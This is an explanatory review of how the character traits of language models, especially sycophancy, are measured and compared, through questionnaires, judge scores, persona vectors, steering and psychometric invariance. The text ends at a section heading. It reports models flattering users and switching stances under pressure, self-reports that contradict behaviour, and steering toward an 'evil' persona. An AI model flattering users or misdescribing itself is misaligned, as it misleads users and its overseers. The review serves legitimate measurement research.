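# Comparing the Character of Different AI Models When Trait Directions Are Model-Specific

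## Scoring a model's character from its answers and from its activations

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, differ in character as well as ability. For example, one model may flatter a user whom another would contradict. Researchers treat such habits as traits and try to measure them. Suppose an auditor has two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect, and wants to know which is more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear instead of the truth.

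The simplest approach is to observe how the models behave. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for 17 models. The researchers asked each model 30 times whether an everyday practice, such as cleaning up after pets, is good or bad, and kept the topic only if at least 80% of the answers agreed. In a new conversation, the user then stated the opposite preference, with no new argument, and the researchers counted how often the model changed sides. Google's Gemma-2-9B changed sides 8.1% of the time, and Mistral-7B did so 55.7% of the time.

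The auditor has a clear answer for this form of sycophancy, but the form is narrow. Testing whether a model reverses its stance doesn't show whether it would praise a bad business plan, and a behavioral test covers only the situations its writers thought to include. This is a reason to also consider the model's self-reports, which are easy to collect, and its activations, which might reveal a disposition that the test questions missed.

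### Questionnaires, judges and internal scores

Self-report questionnaires come from human personality research. Most studies of language models use the Big Five, which describes personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) reproduces a typical prompt, which gives the model a statement and lets it reply only with a number from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The answers to all the items for a trait are combined into a score. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item questionnaire in the voice of 406 fictional characters. Agreeing with one item, "I feel little concern for others", lowers the agreeableness score. The model disagreed with it when answering as the gangster Tony Soprano and agreed strongly when answering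 as the media tycoon Logan Roy. Every model gets the same items and scale, and scoring a model doesn't require access to its internals.

A model's answers about its character may not predict its behavior. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared self-reports with behavior in 11 models and found that Big Five scores predicted essentially nothing about risk-taking, honesty or sycophancy. Questions about a specific intended behavior were more predictive. For sycophancy, the answers correlated at 0.47 with what the model then did, as long as the questionnaire and the task shared one conversation. In separate conversations the correlation collapsed, and the sycophantic behavior itself did not reproduce from one session to the next. These correlations are within each model, across prompts and settings, so they do not directly test a ranking of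 models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) provides evidence about rankings. Direct statements and short scenarios aimed at the same traits put the 25 models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

Judge-scored open answers use ordinary questions instead of a rating scale. The model can respond at any length, and a judge, which is a separate language model with a written rubric, scores each response for the trait, usually from 0 to 100. This method is closer to observing behavior, and it also scores all models on the same scale. However, the score still depends on the choice of questions and on the judge's biases.

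An internal score starts instead from the numbers that a model computes on the way to its text. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, set all these methods side by side. They ran each one with ten sets of prompts, rewording the questionnaire items and varying the open questions, and recorded how much the result moved. Their internal score is a partial hybrid, because they used judge scores to stretch it onto a scale from 0 to 100. For extraversion they obtained these means and standard deviations:

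| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 50-item questionnaire | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 57.5 ± 9.8 |
| 120-item questionnaire | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 74.0 ± 7.1 |
| Judge-scored open answers | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 39.3 ± 4.4 |
| Internal score, rescaled | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 51.0 ± 1.3 |

Llama scores as more extraverted than Alibaba's Qwen on both questionnaires and on the internal score, but Qwen scores higher on the judged answers. The questionnaire gaps are no larger than the spread that rewording alone produces. The internal score is by far the steadiest of the four, but a steady score can still be consistently wrong. Ma and colleagues claim lower variance across prompts, not an absolute calibration that would hold regardless of the judge.

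### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector for the token, a long list of numbers called the activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so the vector is a running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but carries information between layers.

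The vector's length, also called the model's width, ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) lists the dimensions of two widely studied models. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token.

An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A trait direction is a line along which these points shift when the model shows the trait. A trait may not correspond to a straight line, but the approximation works well enough for traits such as sycophancy that researchers now use it routinely.

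### Extracting a trait direction

The usual recipe comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which calls a trait direction a "persona vector". *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) later applied the recipe to OLMo-3, an open model whose developers also released snapshots from its training. The recipe has five steps.

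1. Write contrasting instructions. From a short description of the trait, a strong language model drafts pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used five pairs with 20 questions. They also worked with models not yet trained to follow instructions, and for these they wrote character sketches instead. In their sycophantic pair, one Alex has "an almost pathological compulsion to please" and the other prides himself on intellectual honesty.
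2. Generate responses. The model under study answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Filter. A judge scores every response from 0 to 100, once for whether it shows the intended behavior and once for coherence. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows Chen and colleagues here, sets the bar at 50 on both. Without this step, refusals and half-hearted role-play would blur the contrast.
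4. Average the activations. At a chosen layer, the researchers record the residual stream for every token of a response and take the mean, so that each response becomes a single vector. *SYNC* (2026) gives the reason: a persona belongs to a response as a whole and not to any one token.
5. Subtract. The trait direction is the mean vector of the responses that show the trait minus the mean vector of those that do not.

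In symbols, with $S^+$ and $S^-$ for the two sets of responses and $a_\ell^{(i)}$ for the averaged activation of response $i$ at layer $\ell$:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} a_\ell^{(i)} \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} a_\ell^{(j)}$$

Both sets contain answers to the same questions, so whatever they share (topic, grammar, the habit of answering in paragraphs) largely cancels. But if the filter discards answers to the pet question from one set and keeps them in the other, the direction will slightly reflect that question.

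To score a new activation $a$, one projects it onto the direction, which means measuring how far it reaches along that line:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}$$

Suppose a toy model's activations hold just three numbers. Its sycophantic responses average (5, 2, 6) and its candid ones (2, 2, 2). The trait direction is the difference, (3, 0, 4), which has length 5. Its middle number is 0 because the two averages have the same middle number. The auditor then runs the model with no persona instruction and finds an average activation, its default state, of (3, 2, 3). The projection of this state onto the trait direction is (3×3 + 0×2 + 4×3) / 5 = 4.2. The candid responses have an average projection of 2.8 and the sycophantic ones 7.8, so the default state is nearer the candid end. Without dividing by the direction's length, the auditor would have obtained 21 for the same state.

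The choice of token also matters. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a projection at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the trait will show in the response. This makes internal scores attractive for monitoring, since they can provide a warning before the model starts responding.

The same vector can also change behavior. In steering, one adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model generates text:

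$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it, but large values turn the text into nonsense. Steering helps check the extraction, because we would not expect a direction that merely correlates with sycophantic text to produce more of it. In the standard recipe, researchers also use steering to choose the layer, keeping the one where it has the strongest effect.

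However, a direction that detects a trait well can be less effective at steering it. Frising and Balcells found their directions differently, using linear regression to fit the questionnaire scores of the 406 characters to the model's activations. The directions worked as probes, separating adjectives typical of a trait from adjectives opposed to it. When used for steering, they reliably shifted the model's forced choices between statements but had limited influence on its open-ended writing.

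A single model can also have more than one direction for the same trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the direction for an "evil" persona from character descriptions, from dialogues and from short stories. All three directions steered the model toward evil, but the cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Changing the judge had much less effect. For all four traits they studied, the directions obtained with two different judges had similarities of at least 0.93. A comparison of two models therefore needs to use the same extraction method for both, especially the same kind of text to bring out the trait. Otherwise, part of the difference will come from the method.

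### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built a different kind of direction, one that starts from characters and needs no description of a trait. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, among them gamer, oracle and hive, they wrote five system prompts and combined them with 240 questions, which made 1,200 responses per role. A judge sorted the responses by whether the model had fully taken on the role, had taken it on while still presenting itself as an AI, or had not taken it on at all. The researchers also put the same questions to each model with neutral instructions or none, and so obtained its default state. The Assistant Axis is the difference between that state and the average of the fully role-played characters:

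$$v_{\text{axis}} = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

A high projection onto this axis means that the model is behaving as its usual helpful self, and a low projection means that it has slipped into some other character. In simulated conversations, coding and writing tasks kept the models near the Assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and discussions of the models' own nature moved them away from it.

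The axis does not measure a specific trait like sycophancy. Lu and colleagues note that the roles of angel and demon lie about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gives harmful answers more often. One end of the axis is also defined as each model's own default, so a fawning assistant and a blunt one both sit at the Assistant end of their own axes. The projection therefore tells an auditor how far a model has moved from its default character, but not what that character is.

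### What does not carry over between models

An auditor who extracts a sycophancy direction from Qwen2.5-7B cannot project Llama-3.1-8B's activations onto it, because the direction has 3,584 entries and the activations have 4,096. Even if the widths matched, the projection would not be meaningful. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with the weights that read from it and write to it, without changing what the model does. The individual coordinates therefore have no fixed meaning that a second model would share. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) likewise concludes that directions from different model families cannot be compared directly when their width or basis differs.

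Extracting a new direction in each model with the same recipe avoids this problem, but the resulting scores are hard to compare because activations are larger in some models than in others. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that activation size varied substantially even over the training of a single model, and they had to rescale their steering formula to compensate. If the toy model's default state scores 4.2 on its own direction and another model's scores 12.4 on its own, the second model may be more sycophantic, or its activations may just be larger.

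So neither the vector nor the number carries over from one model to another by itself, and the auditor's question becomes three questions that can have different answers.

- Do the two directions stand for the same trait? One might track agreement with false claims and the other a warm tone.
- Do the scores share a unit and a zero? Psychometricians would ask for measurement invariance, under which equal amounts of a trait yield equal expected scores in every group.
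- Do the scores predict behavior equally well in both models? If the direction follows sycophantic behavior closely in Gemma-2-9B and only loosely in Mistral-7B, a high score is good evidence about the first model and poor evidence about the second, even on a common scale.

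## When two scores measure the same trait on the same scale

Psychologists ran into the problem of units and zeros long before language models existed, because they wanted to use the same personality tests in different countries and languages. They usually describe it with a linear equation. For the answer $X$ to one questionnaire item,

$$X = \alpha + \lambda\,\xi + \varepsilon$$

Here $\xi$ is the respondent's true amount of the trait, which nobody can observe directly, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The intercept $\alpha$ is the expected answer when the trait is zero. The loading $\lambda$ is how many points the expected answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The equation can also describe an internal score, with the projection in place of the answer.

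*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation to explain measurement invariance. It adopts a strict definition from the psychometrician William Meredith: respondents with the same amount of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they come from. Comparing the groups' average scores requires only that such respondents have the same expected answers, so the noise may differ between groups.

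### Structure, loadings and intercepts

Suppose that model A has an intercept of 0 and a loading of 1 on a sycophancy scale, and that model B has an intercept of 2 and a loading of 0.5. Their expected scores are then:

| True trait level (same in both models) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The two models are equally sycophantic in every row, but B scores higher at level 3 and A scores higher at level 5, because the two lines cross at level 4. Models with equal scores can also differ in sycophancy. If both score 5.0, A is at level 5 and B is at level 6. Repeating the test would not help, since these numbers contain no noise.

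Psychometricians look for such problems in a fixed order, and each level of invariance permits more comparisons than the one before.

- **Same structure (configural invariance).** The same items belong together in both groups. An auditor may then say that both models have a trait of this kind, but may not compare their numbers. For internal scores, this is the question of whether two directions stand for the same trait.
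- **Same loadings (metric invariance).** The unit is now shared, so changes are comparable. Subtracting one expected score from another gives $\lambda(\xi_2 - \xi_1)$, in which the intercept has cancelled.
- **Same intercepts (scalar invariance).** The zero is shared as well. Only now may the auditor say that one model is more sycophantic than the other.

Models A and B don't meet the requirement of equal loadings. If further training made both more sycophantic by one unit, A's score would rise by 1 and B's by 0.5, so A would seem to have changed twice as much. If B's loading were also 1, the changes would match, but B would still score two points higher than A at the same level of sycophancy.

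Some psychometricians add a fourth level, strict invariance, at which the noise is equal too. Comparing averages doesn't require it, but it matters for how far to trust a single score, and therefore for whether scores predict behavior equally well in both models.

Not everyone accepts these standards. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses an index of "emancipative values" from human survey research. The index lacks invariance across countries, and its creator, Christian Welzel, rejects the strict requirement. His position is defensible when many groups are involved. If a researcher correlates the index with some other fact about dozens of countries, errors in the individual intercepts may largely average out. An auditor comparing two models can't rely on this averaging, so an error in either model's intercept directly affects the comparison.

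### What a shared questionnaire standardizes

Giving every model the same items and scoring rule standardizes how answers become numbers, but $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ can still differ between models because they depend on how each model responds to the items.

One reason for intercepts to differ is response bias, a tendency to favor one end of the scale regardless of what the item asks. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured it in 56 models with a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. They wrote the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

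$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ the trait and $b_i$ the bias. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for an item such as "I worry about things", which indicates neuroticism, and −1 for a reversed item such as "I keep my cool". A neurotic respondent scores high on the first and low on the second, whereas a respondent with a positive bias scores high on both. The correlation $\rho$ between respondents' averages on the two kinds of item therefore shows whether they differ mainly in the trait or in the bias. The bias accounts for a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the systematic variation between respondents.

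For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models, which implies a bias share of 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, the bias share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Five of the models answered every item with the same number.

A questionnaire with as many reversed items as direct ones cancels a model's tendency to agree regardless of content. On a neuroticism questionnaire, a model that always answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 scores 4 on the direct items and 2 on the reversed ones, after the scorer flips them. Its average is 3, so it looks moderately neurotic even though its answers had nothing to do with neuroticism. With direct items alone, it would have scored 4. Meyer and colleagues show that one can manufacture a model's profile by choosing the items.

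Balancing corrects only the intercept. The equation still assumes that every respondent reacts to item content with the same strength, or loading, so a model with half the usual loading would look like one with a milder character.

More capable models have less response bias, but they still have some. Across the instruments that allowed the comparison, the average size of the bias was 0.48 in open-weight models and 0.23 in proprietary ones, which included GPT-5.4 and several Claude models. It was 0.09 for the average person.

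### Evidence from human personality tests

Response bias concerns the intercepts. Researchers test the structure and the loadings with factor analysis, which identifies groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, were early to apply it to language models. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 fill in the 60-item BFI-2, a standard Big Five inventory, while playing 100 personas, such as a vegan who works in marketing and practices yoga daily.

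People's answers to this inventory fall into five blocks, one for each trait. None of the three language models produced these blocks under any of the prompting methods. The researchers also measured how well a five-factor model fitted the answers, using an index on which 0.95 counts as acceptable. The best result was 0.58 for GPT-4, 0.36 for GPT-3.5 and 0.32 for Llama 2. A human sample reached only 0.71 on a related questionnaire, so the gap between the language models and people is smaller than the 0.95 threshold suggests. Stronger evidence of a difference comes from a refined five-factor model that divides each trait into three facets and allows for a general tendency to agree. It fitted human answers acceptably or nearly so, but the estimation never converged for the language models.

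Invariance had therefore failed at the first level, and the researchers saw no point in testing the loadings and intercepts. Yet Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of agreement between a scale's items, was between 0.70 and 0.94 for the three models, which psychologists would normally accept. Meyer and colleagues later attributed such high alphas to response bias, which alone produces values of 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with few or no reversed items because it pushes all the answers in the same direction. On balanced scales, the agreement between items fell to about zero.

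The 2026 position paper by Sühr and colleagues includes an item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", whose loadings differ between people and GPT-4. In a sample of 470 people, it loaded at 0.60 on open-mindedness and at no more than 0.22 on any other trait. Over 100 runs of GPT-4, it loaded at 0.25 on open-mindedness, 0.24 on neuroticism and −0.21 on conscientiousness. The square of a standardized loading is the share of variation that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explains 36% of the variation in people's answers to this item and about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's. This example covers only one item and an old model. The analysis also treats random variation between runs as variation between individuals, and it had to exclude 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

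### Comparability between models

Sühr and colleagues give a general reason to doubt that a test that fails to carry over from people to models would still work the same way in all models. Their example is MMLU, a knowledge benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on legal texts would raise its overall score, but it would be absurd to conclude that its general intelligence had risen. Developers train their models on different data and to different degrees, so the same score can come from different mixtures of strengths. A sycophancy questionnaire has the same weakness if one developer has trained its model not to flatter and another has trained its model not to change sides under pressure.

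Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested this directly. A digital twin is a language model that receives information about a real person and answers as that person would. They took a survey of about 2,000 Americans and had four recent models (DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen 3.5 Plus, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b) fill in a 44-item Big Five inventory as each respondent. The prompt had seven versions, ranging from demographic facts alone to nearly everything the survey had recorded.

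They treated the items as a network, in which related items have stronger ties, instead of using ordinary factor analysis. An item's loading is the total strength of its ties to other items in its cluster. To see which differences in loadings were larger than chance would produce, they shuffled the answers between the two groups many times and compared the real differences with those in the shuffled data.

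No model matched the human loadings under any version of the prompt, and more than half of the items differed. When the prompts contained only demographic facts, 16 to 22 of the 44 items also loaded differently from one model to another. The extent of the problem depends on the questionnaire, though. With a 60-item inventory and data from 702 other people, fewer than half of the items differed between people and models.

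Zhang and Ma did not test the intercepts. The models' answers bunch together more than people's do, and the researchers argue that this would make equal intercepts almost impossible in a conventional analysis. So even a perfect result in their test would have let an auditor compare changes in a trait between two models, but not the trait's level in each.

### Repairing a comparison

When two scales differ only in their units and zero points, a linear formula can convert one to the other, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Psychometricians call this linking. In the example above, B scores 3.5 where A scores 3.0, and 4.5 where A scores 5.0. Doubling B's score and subtracting 4 turns 3.5 into 3.0 and 4.5 into 5.0, and the crossing disappears. We can calculate this formula once we have two points at which the models are known to be equally sycophantic. Linking methods differ in how they find those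 points.

Two versions of an exam can share some questions, called common items. If a common item comes out harder in one version's analysis than in the other's, the gap shows how far apart the two scales are. All language models can take the same items, so sharing them takes no extra work, but the method assumes that the common items work the same way in both groups of test takers.

**Detecting items that behave differently.** An item shows differential item functioning when respondents with equal amounts of the trait answer it differently depending on their group. A raw difference in answers isn't enough to show this, because the groups may differ in the trait itself. For example, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) charts how each model's answers to questionnaire items differ between Chinese and English. A gap on one item could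 mean that the translation changed the item, or that the model presents a different character in Chinese. Separating these explanations requires holding the trait constant.

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 AI models the same 250 math problems in 11 languages and estimated how hard each problem was in each language. In their simplest statistical model, the probability of a correct answer depends only on the AI model's mathematical ability minus the problem's difficulty. They put each language on the same scale as English by using the quarter of the problems whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages as common items. They then checked whether each remaining problem was harder or easier than this alignment predicted. Depending on the language, they flagged between 34% and 63% of the problems.

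The groups in their study are languages, though one could compare groups of models in the same way. An item's difficulty would then be how much of the trait a model needs before it agrees with the item. But if one group scored one point higher on every item of a sycophancy scale for some reason other than sycophancy, no item would stand out, and we couldn't distinguish this shift from a real difference in sycophancy using the questionnaire alone.

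**Common test-takers.** If the same people take two tests, you can use their results to convert one test's scale into the other's. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, with more than 3,000 language models as the test-takers. Five benchmarks contained too many questions to analyze at once, so they split them into subsets of at least 100 questions and estimated a separate scale for each subset. Because every model had answered every question, they could shift and stretch the scales until the models' abilities had the same mean and spread on each. They could then choose the most informative questions for each model. On HellaSwag, a commonsense reasoning test with 5,600 questions, 41 questions were enough to estimate a model's ability with an average error of 0.157, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3.

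This method suits ability benchmarks because any model can take any test. Each trait direction applies to only one model, so the auditor has to find matching points another way, for instance by using states of the two models that a judge rates as equally sycophantic.

Survey researchers use anchoring vignettes when they suspect that people understand a rating scale differently. Each respondent rates short descriptions of a few fictional characters and then rates themselves on the same scale. The researcher compares the self-rating with the character ratings. Suppose two models rate three fictional assistants for sycophancy, one that flatters mildly, one moderately and one heavily. The first model rates them 2, 3 and 5, and the second rates them 3, 4 and 5. Both give themselves a 3. The first rates itself level with the moderate flatterer and the second with the mild one, so by their own accounts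 the first is more sycophantic, although their self-ratings are equal.

The method assumes that both models interpret each description as showing the same amount of flattery, and that each model applies the same standard to itself as to the characters. The second assumption is doubtful for language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* measured guardedness, roughly the tendency to refuse ambiguous requests. Claude Opus 4.6's self-report put it about two standard deviations below the average model in guardedness, but human raters who read its responses placed it slightly above average. Vignettes can't correct a mistaken self-description, because they only adjust for how a model uses the scale.

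Another shortcut is to force two sets of scores to have the same distribution. Zhang and Ma tried a version called equipercentile equating, which replaces an answer at, say, the model's 80th percentile with the answer at the human 80th percentile. It made the twins' answers correlate less well with those of the real people. The more basic problem for an auditor is that if one model really is more sycophantic than another overall, giving both the same average erases the difference the auditor wanted to measure.

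### One model is not a population

Everything so far has relied on populations. The formula for a loading makes this explicit:

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X, \xi)}{\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}$$

A single model with a fixed character has only one value of $\xi$, so the variance of $\xi$ is zero and the ratio is undefined. Sühr and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023. Without personas, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave identical answers to most items however much randomness the researchers allowed, so the answers varied too little for factor analysis. One could therefore object that asking whether Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B meet the conditions for invariance makes no more sense than asking how height correlates with weight in one person.

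One reply is to treat each model as a person and many models as the population. This has worked reasonably well for ability. Li and colleagues had thousands of models, and their estimates for the questions carried over fairly well to held-out model families. Studies of character have far fewer models. The 25-model study derived five traits from 240 direct statements about typical model behavior, such as unsolicited disclaimers. The same five traits appeared in both halves of the data, but both halves contained the same 25 models, so this shows that those models answer consistently, not that other models would show the same structure.

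Leaving out one developer at a time is a more demanding test. Most of the structure remained, but the verbosity trait changed greatly without OpenAI's four models. Its similarity to the original dropped to 0.611, below the 0.95 threshold for equivalence. Verbosity was also the only one of the five traits on which the models' self-descriptions nearly matched human ratings.

The models in such a population aren't independent either. Sühr and colleagues count about 4,500 entries on one public leaderboard, many of which derive from a handful of pretrained models. Even a large and varied population would not settle the auditor's case, because it yields an average line for all models or for all models of a family. If models A and B from the table above were among the 56 that Meyer and colleagues tested, the analysis would still use one loading for all the models, which could not be right for both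 A and B.

The other reply is to treat each model as a population by having it play many personas. Each model then has its own variation and loadings, so one can test invariance between two specific models, as Zhang and Ma did. But these loadings describe how a model portrays people. How accurately a model plays flatterers and blunt critics would reveal little about how much it flatters users when it isn't playing a persona.

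The results also depend on the choice of personas. In the comparison with human answers, Gemma-4-31B reproduced the Big Five clusters under all seven versions of the prompt, but Qwen 3.5 Plus did so under only one. A persona can also imply more than its author intended. In Zhang and Ma's example, telling a model that it is 65 years old may also suggest retirement, poor health and a lower income.

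For internal scores the second reply is more promising, because the extraction recipe already uses instructions to make a trait stronger or weaker within one model. The population then consists of states of the model, and a judge can rate the behavior in each state. The loading is how much the internal score rises when the rated behavior rises by one point, and it is well defined for a single model. Sühr and colleagues regard this freedom to intervene as an advantage over psychology, since researchers can't rerun a person with one instruction changed. But rated behavior takes the place of the unobservable trait, so the judge's errors enter the scale. The default state, which the auditor cares about, must also fall on the same line relating internal score to rated behavior as the states that the instructions produced.

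## Why raw activation scores cannot be compared between models

The line relating a model's internal score to its behavior has a loading and an intercept, and both can differ between two models that behave identically. We can show this without an experiment, because we can rewrite a model's weights to change its activations without changing its outputs. A comparison of internal scores therefore has to account for the basis (the coordinates a model uses for its activations), the unit and the zero.

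### Basis

Most current open-weight models normalize the residual stream before each layer uses it. The usual operation, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

With $F_\ell$ for the layer's own computation, the stream becomes:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F_\ell(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x_\ell))$$

Suppose we rotate every activation by the same matrix $G$, so that $x$ becomes $xG$. Rotation preserves length, so RMSNorm returns its old result, rotated. We then multiply the weights that take input from the stream by the inverse rotation, so that each layer receives the same input as before. Finally, we multiply the weights that write to the stream by $G$, which puts the layer's result into the new coordinates:

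$$x_\ell G + F_\ell(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x_\ell))\,G = x_{\ell+1}G$$

The same argument applies at the next layer, and the output weights, which produce the token probabilities, undo the rotation at the end. *ARO* (2026) points out that the rotation has to be the same for the initial token vectors, all the layers and the output weights. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) uses such rotations to align separately trained models before averaging their weights. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models so that they can be compressed to run on 4-bit numbers.

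Some models instead use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the vector's entries. This removes the vector's component along the direction in which all entries are equal, so an arbitrary rotation would change the model's outputs. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to move the subtraction into neighboring weights, which gives an equivalent model with RMSNorm.

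The toy model from the first section has the trait direction (3, 0, 4) and the default state (3, 2, 3), which scores 4.2. A rotation can turn the direction into (5, 0, 0) and the default state into (4.2, 2, −0.6). Both versions of the model write the same text, but their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If the auditor applied the old direction to the new activations, the score would be 2.04. Extracting the direction again from the rotated model gives 4.2, because rotating two vectors together doesn't change their dot product. A difference in basis therefore doesn't distort the score on a newly extracted direction.

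*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers with the same architecture but different random starting weights compute the same function up to a rotation. Its evidence comes from small models, the largest with 70 million parameters. Llama and Qwen differ in width and training data, so a rotation can't be the whole difference between them.

### Unit

Now suppose we multiply everything the model writes to the residual stream, including the initial token vectors, by a positive constant $g$. RMSNorm divides by the size of the vector, so the constant cancels and $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(gx) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$. Each layer receives its old input, and the new stream is $g$ times the old one:

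$$g\,x_\ell + g\,F_\ell(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x_\ell)) = g\,x_{\ell+1}$$

A final normalization before the output removes $g$. The cancellation is not quite exact in practice, because RMSNorm adds a tiny constant to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but the outputs stay essentially the same. The scores don't. The trait direction is a difference between activations, so it also grows by the factor $g$, and the projection becomes

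$$s' = \frac{(g a)\cdot(g v)}{\lVert g v\rVert} = g\,s$$

With $g = 3$, the toy model's default state scores 12.6 instead of 4.2, although users would get the same answers.

Real models differ in scale by far more than a factor of three. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B at a layer just under halfway through each model. The typical length of an activation was about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. A projection of 50 would be impossible for an activation of length 10 and negligible for one of length 40,000.

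They also measured how much activations vary among texts with the same label, such as positive reviews. The average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. Variance is in squared units, so a typical deviation was roughly 630 to 840 times as large in Gemma. The activation lengths differ by a factor of about 4,000, so no single conversion factor would match both the lengths and the spreads.

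The scale of a model's activations may depend partly on its developer's training recipe. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found similar activation lengths across three generations of OLMo, but large differences between OLMo and other families. Comparisons in raw units can be misleading even within a family. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters toward concepts such as Paris. When they added the same multiple of the raw direction in each model, larger models seemed easier to steer. But the direction's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size, so the steering was stronger in some models than in others relative to their activations.

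The trend was no longer significant after expressing the push as a fraction of the activation's length and choosing the layer and strength on separate concepts. Correcting the units, the outcome measure, or the choice of layer and strength was also enough on its own to remove the trend. Raw units were therefore one of several causes, and a moderate increase with size is still consistent with the data.

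### Zero

Rotation and scaling both leave the zero vector where it is, so the problem with the zero has a different source. A projection of zero means that the activation has no component along the trait direction. It would be convenient if this also meant that the model showed none of the trait. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, give two reasons to doubt it: the typical level of most behaviors in a model is not "none", and typical activations lie far from the origin. They measure from a reference activation $a_0$ that shows a known degree of the behavior:

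$$p = \frac{v \cdot (a - a_0)}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

If the toy model's average candid response is the reference, candid responses score 0 on average, sycophantic ones score 1 and the default state scores 0.28. The candid average had a projection of 2.8 relative to the origin, but that number does not measure how sycophantic the candid responses were.

Marshall and colleagues found that the reference point can also matter for steering. One model produced gibberish when they set the refusal component of its activations to zero, but its text stayed coherent when they set the component to its average level on harmless requests.

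In models with LayerNorm, adding the same number to every activation entry moves the activations relative to the origin without changing the outputs, because LayerNorm subtracts the average entry. But it does shift the projection onto any trait direction whose entries don't sum to zero. In the toy model, adding 1 to every entry would raise every score by 1.4. In models with RMSNorm, the same shift would change the outputs, because RMSNorm measures length from the origin. Even there, the origin doesn't necessarily represent a neutral level of sycophancy.

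### Dividing by a length

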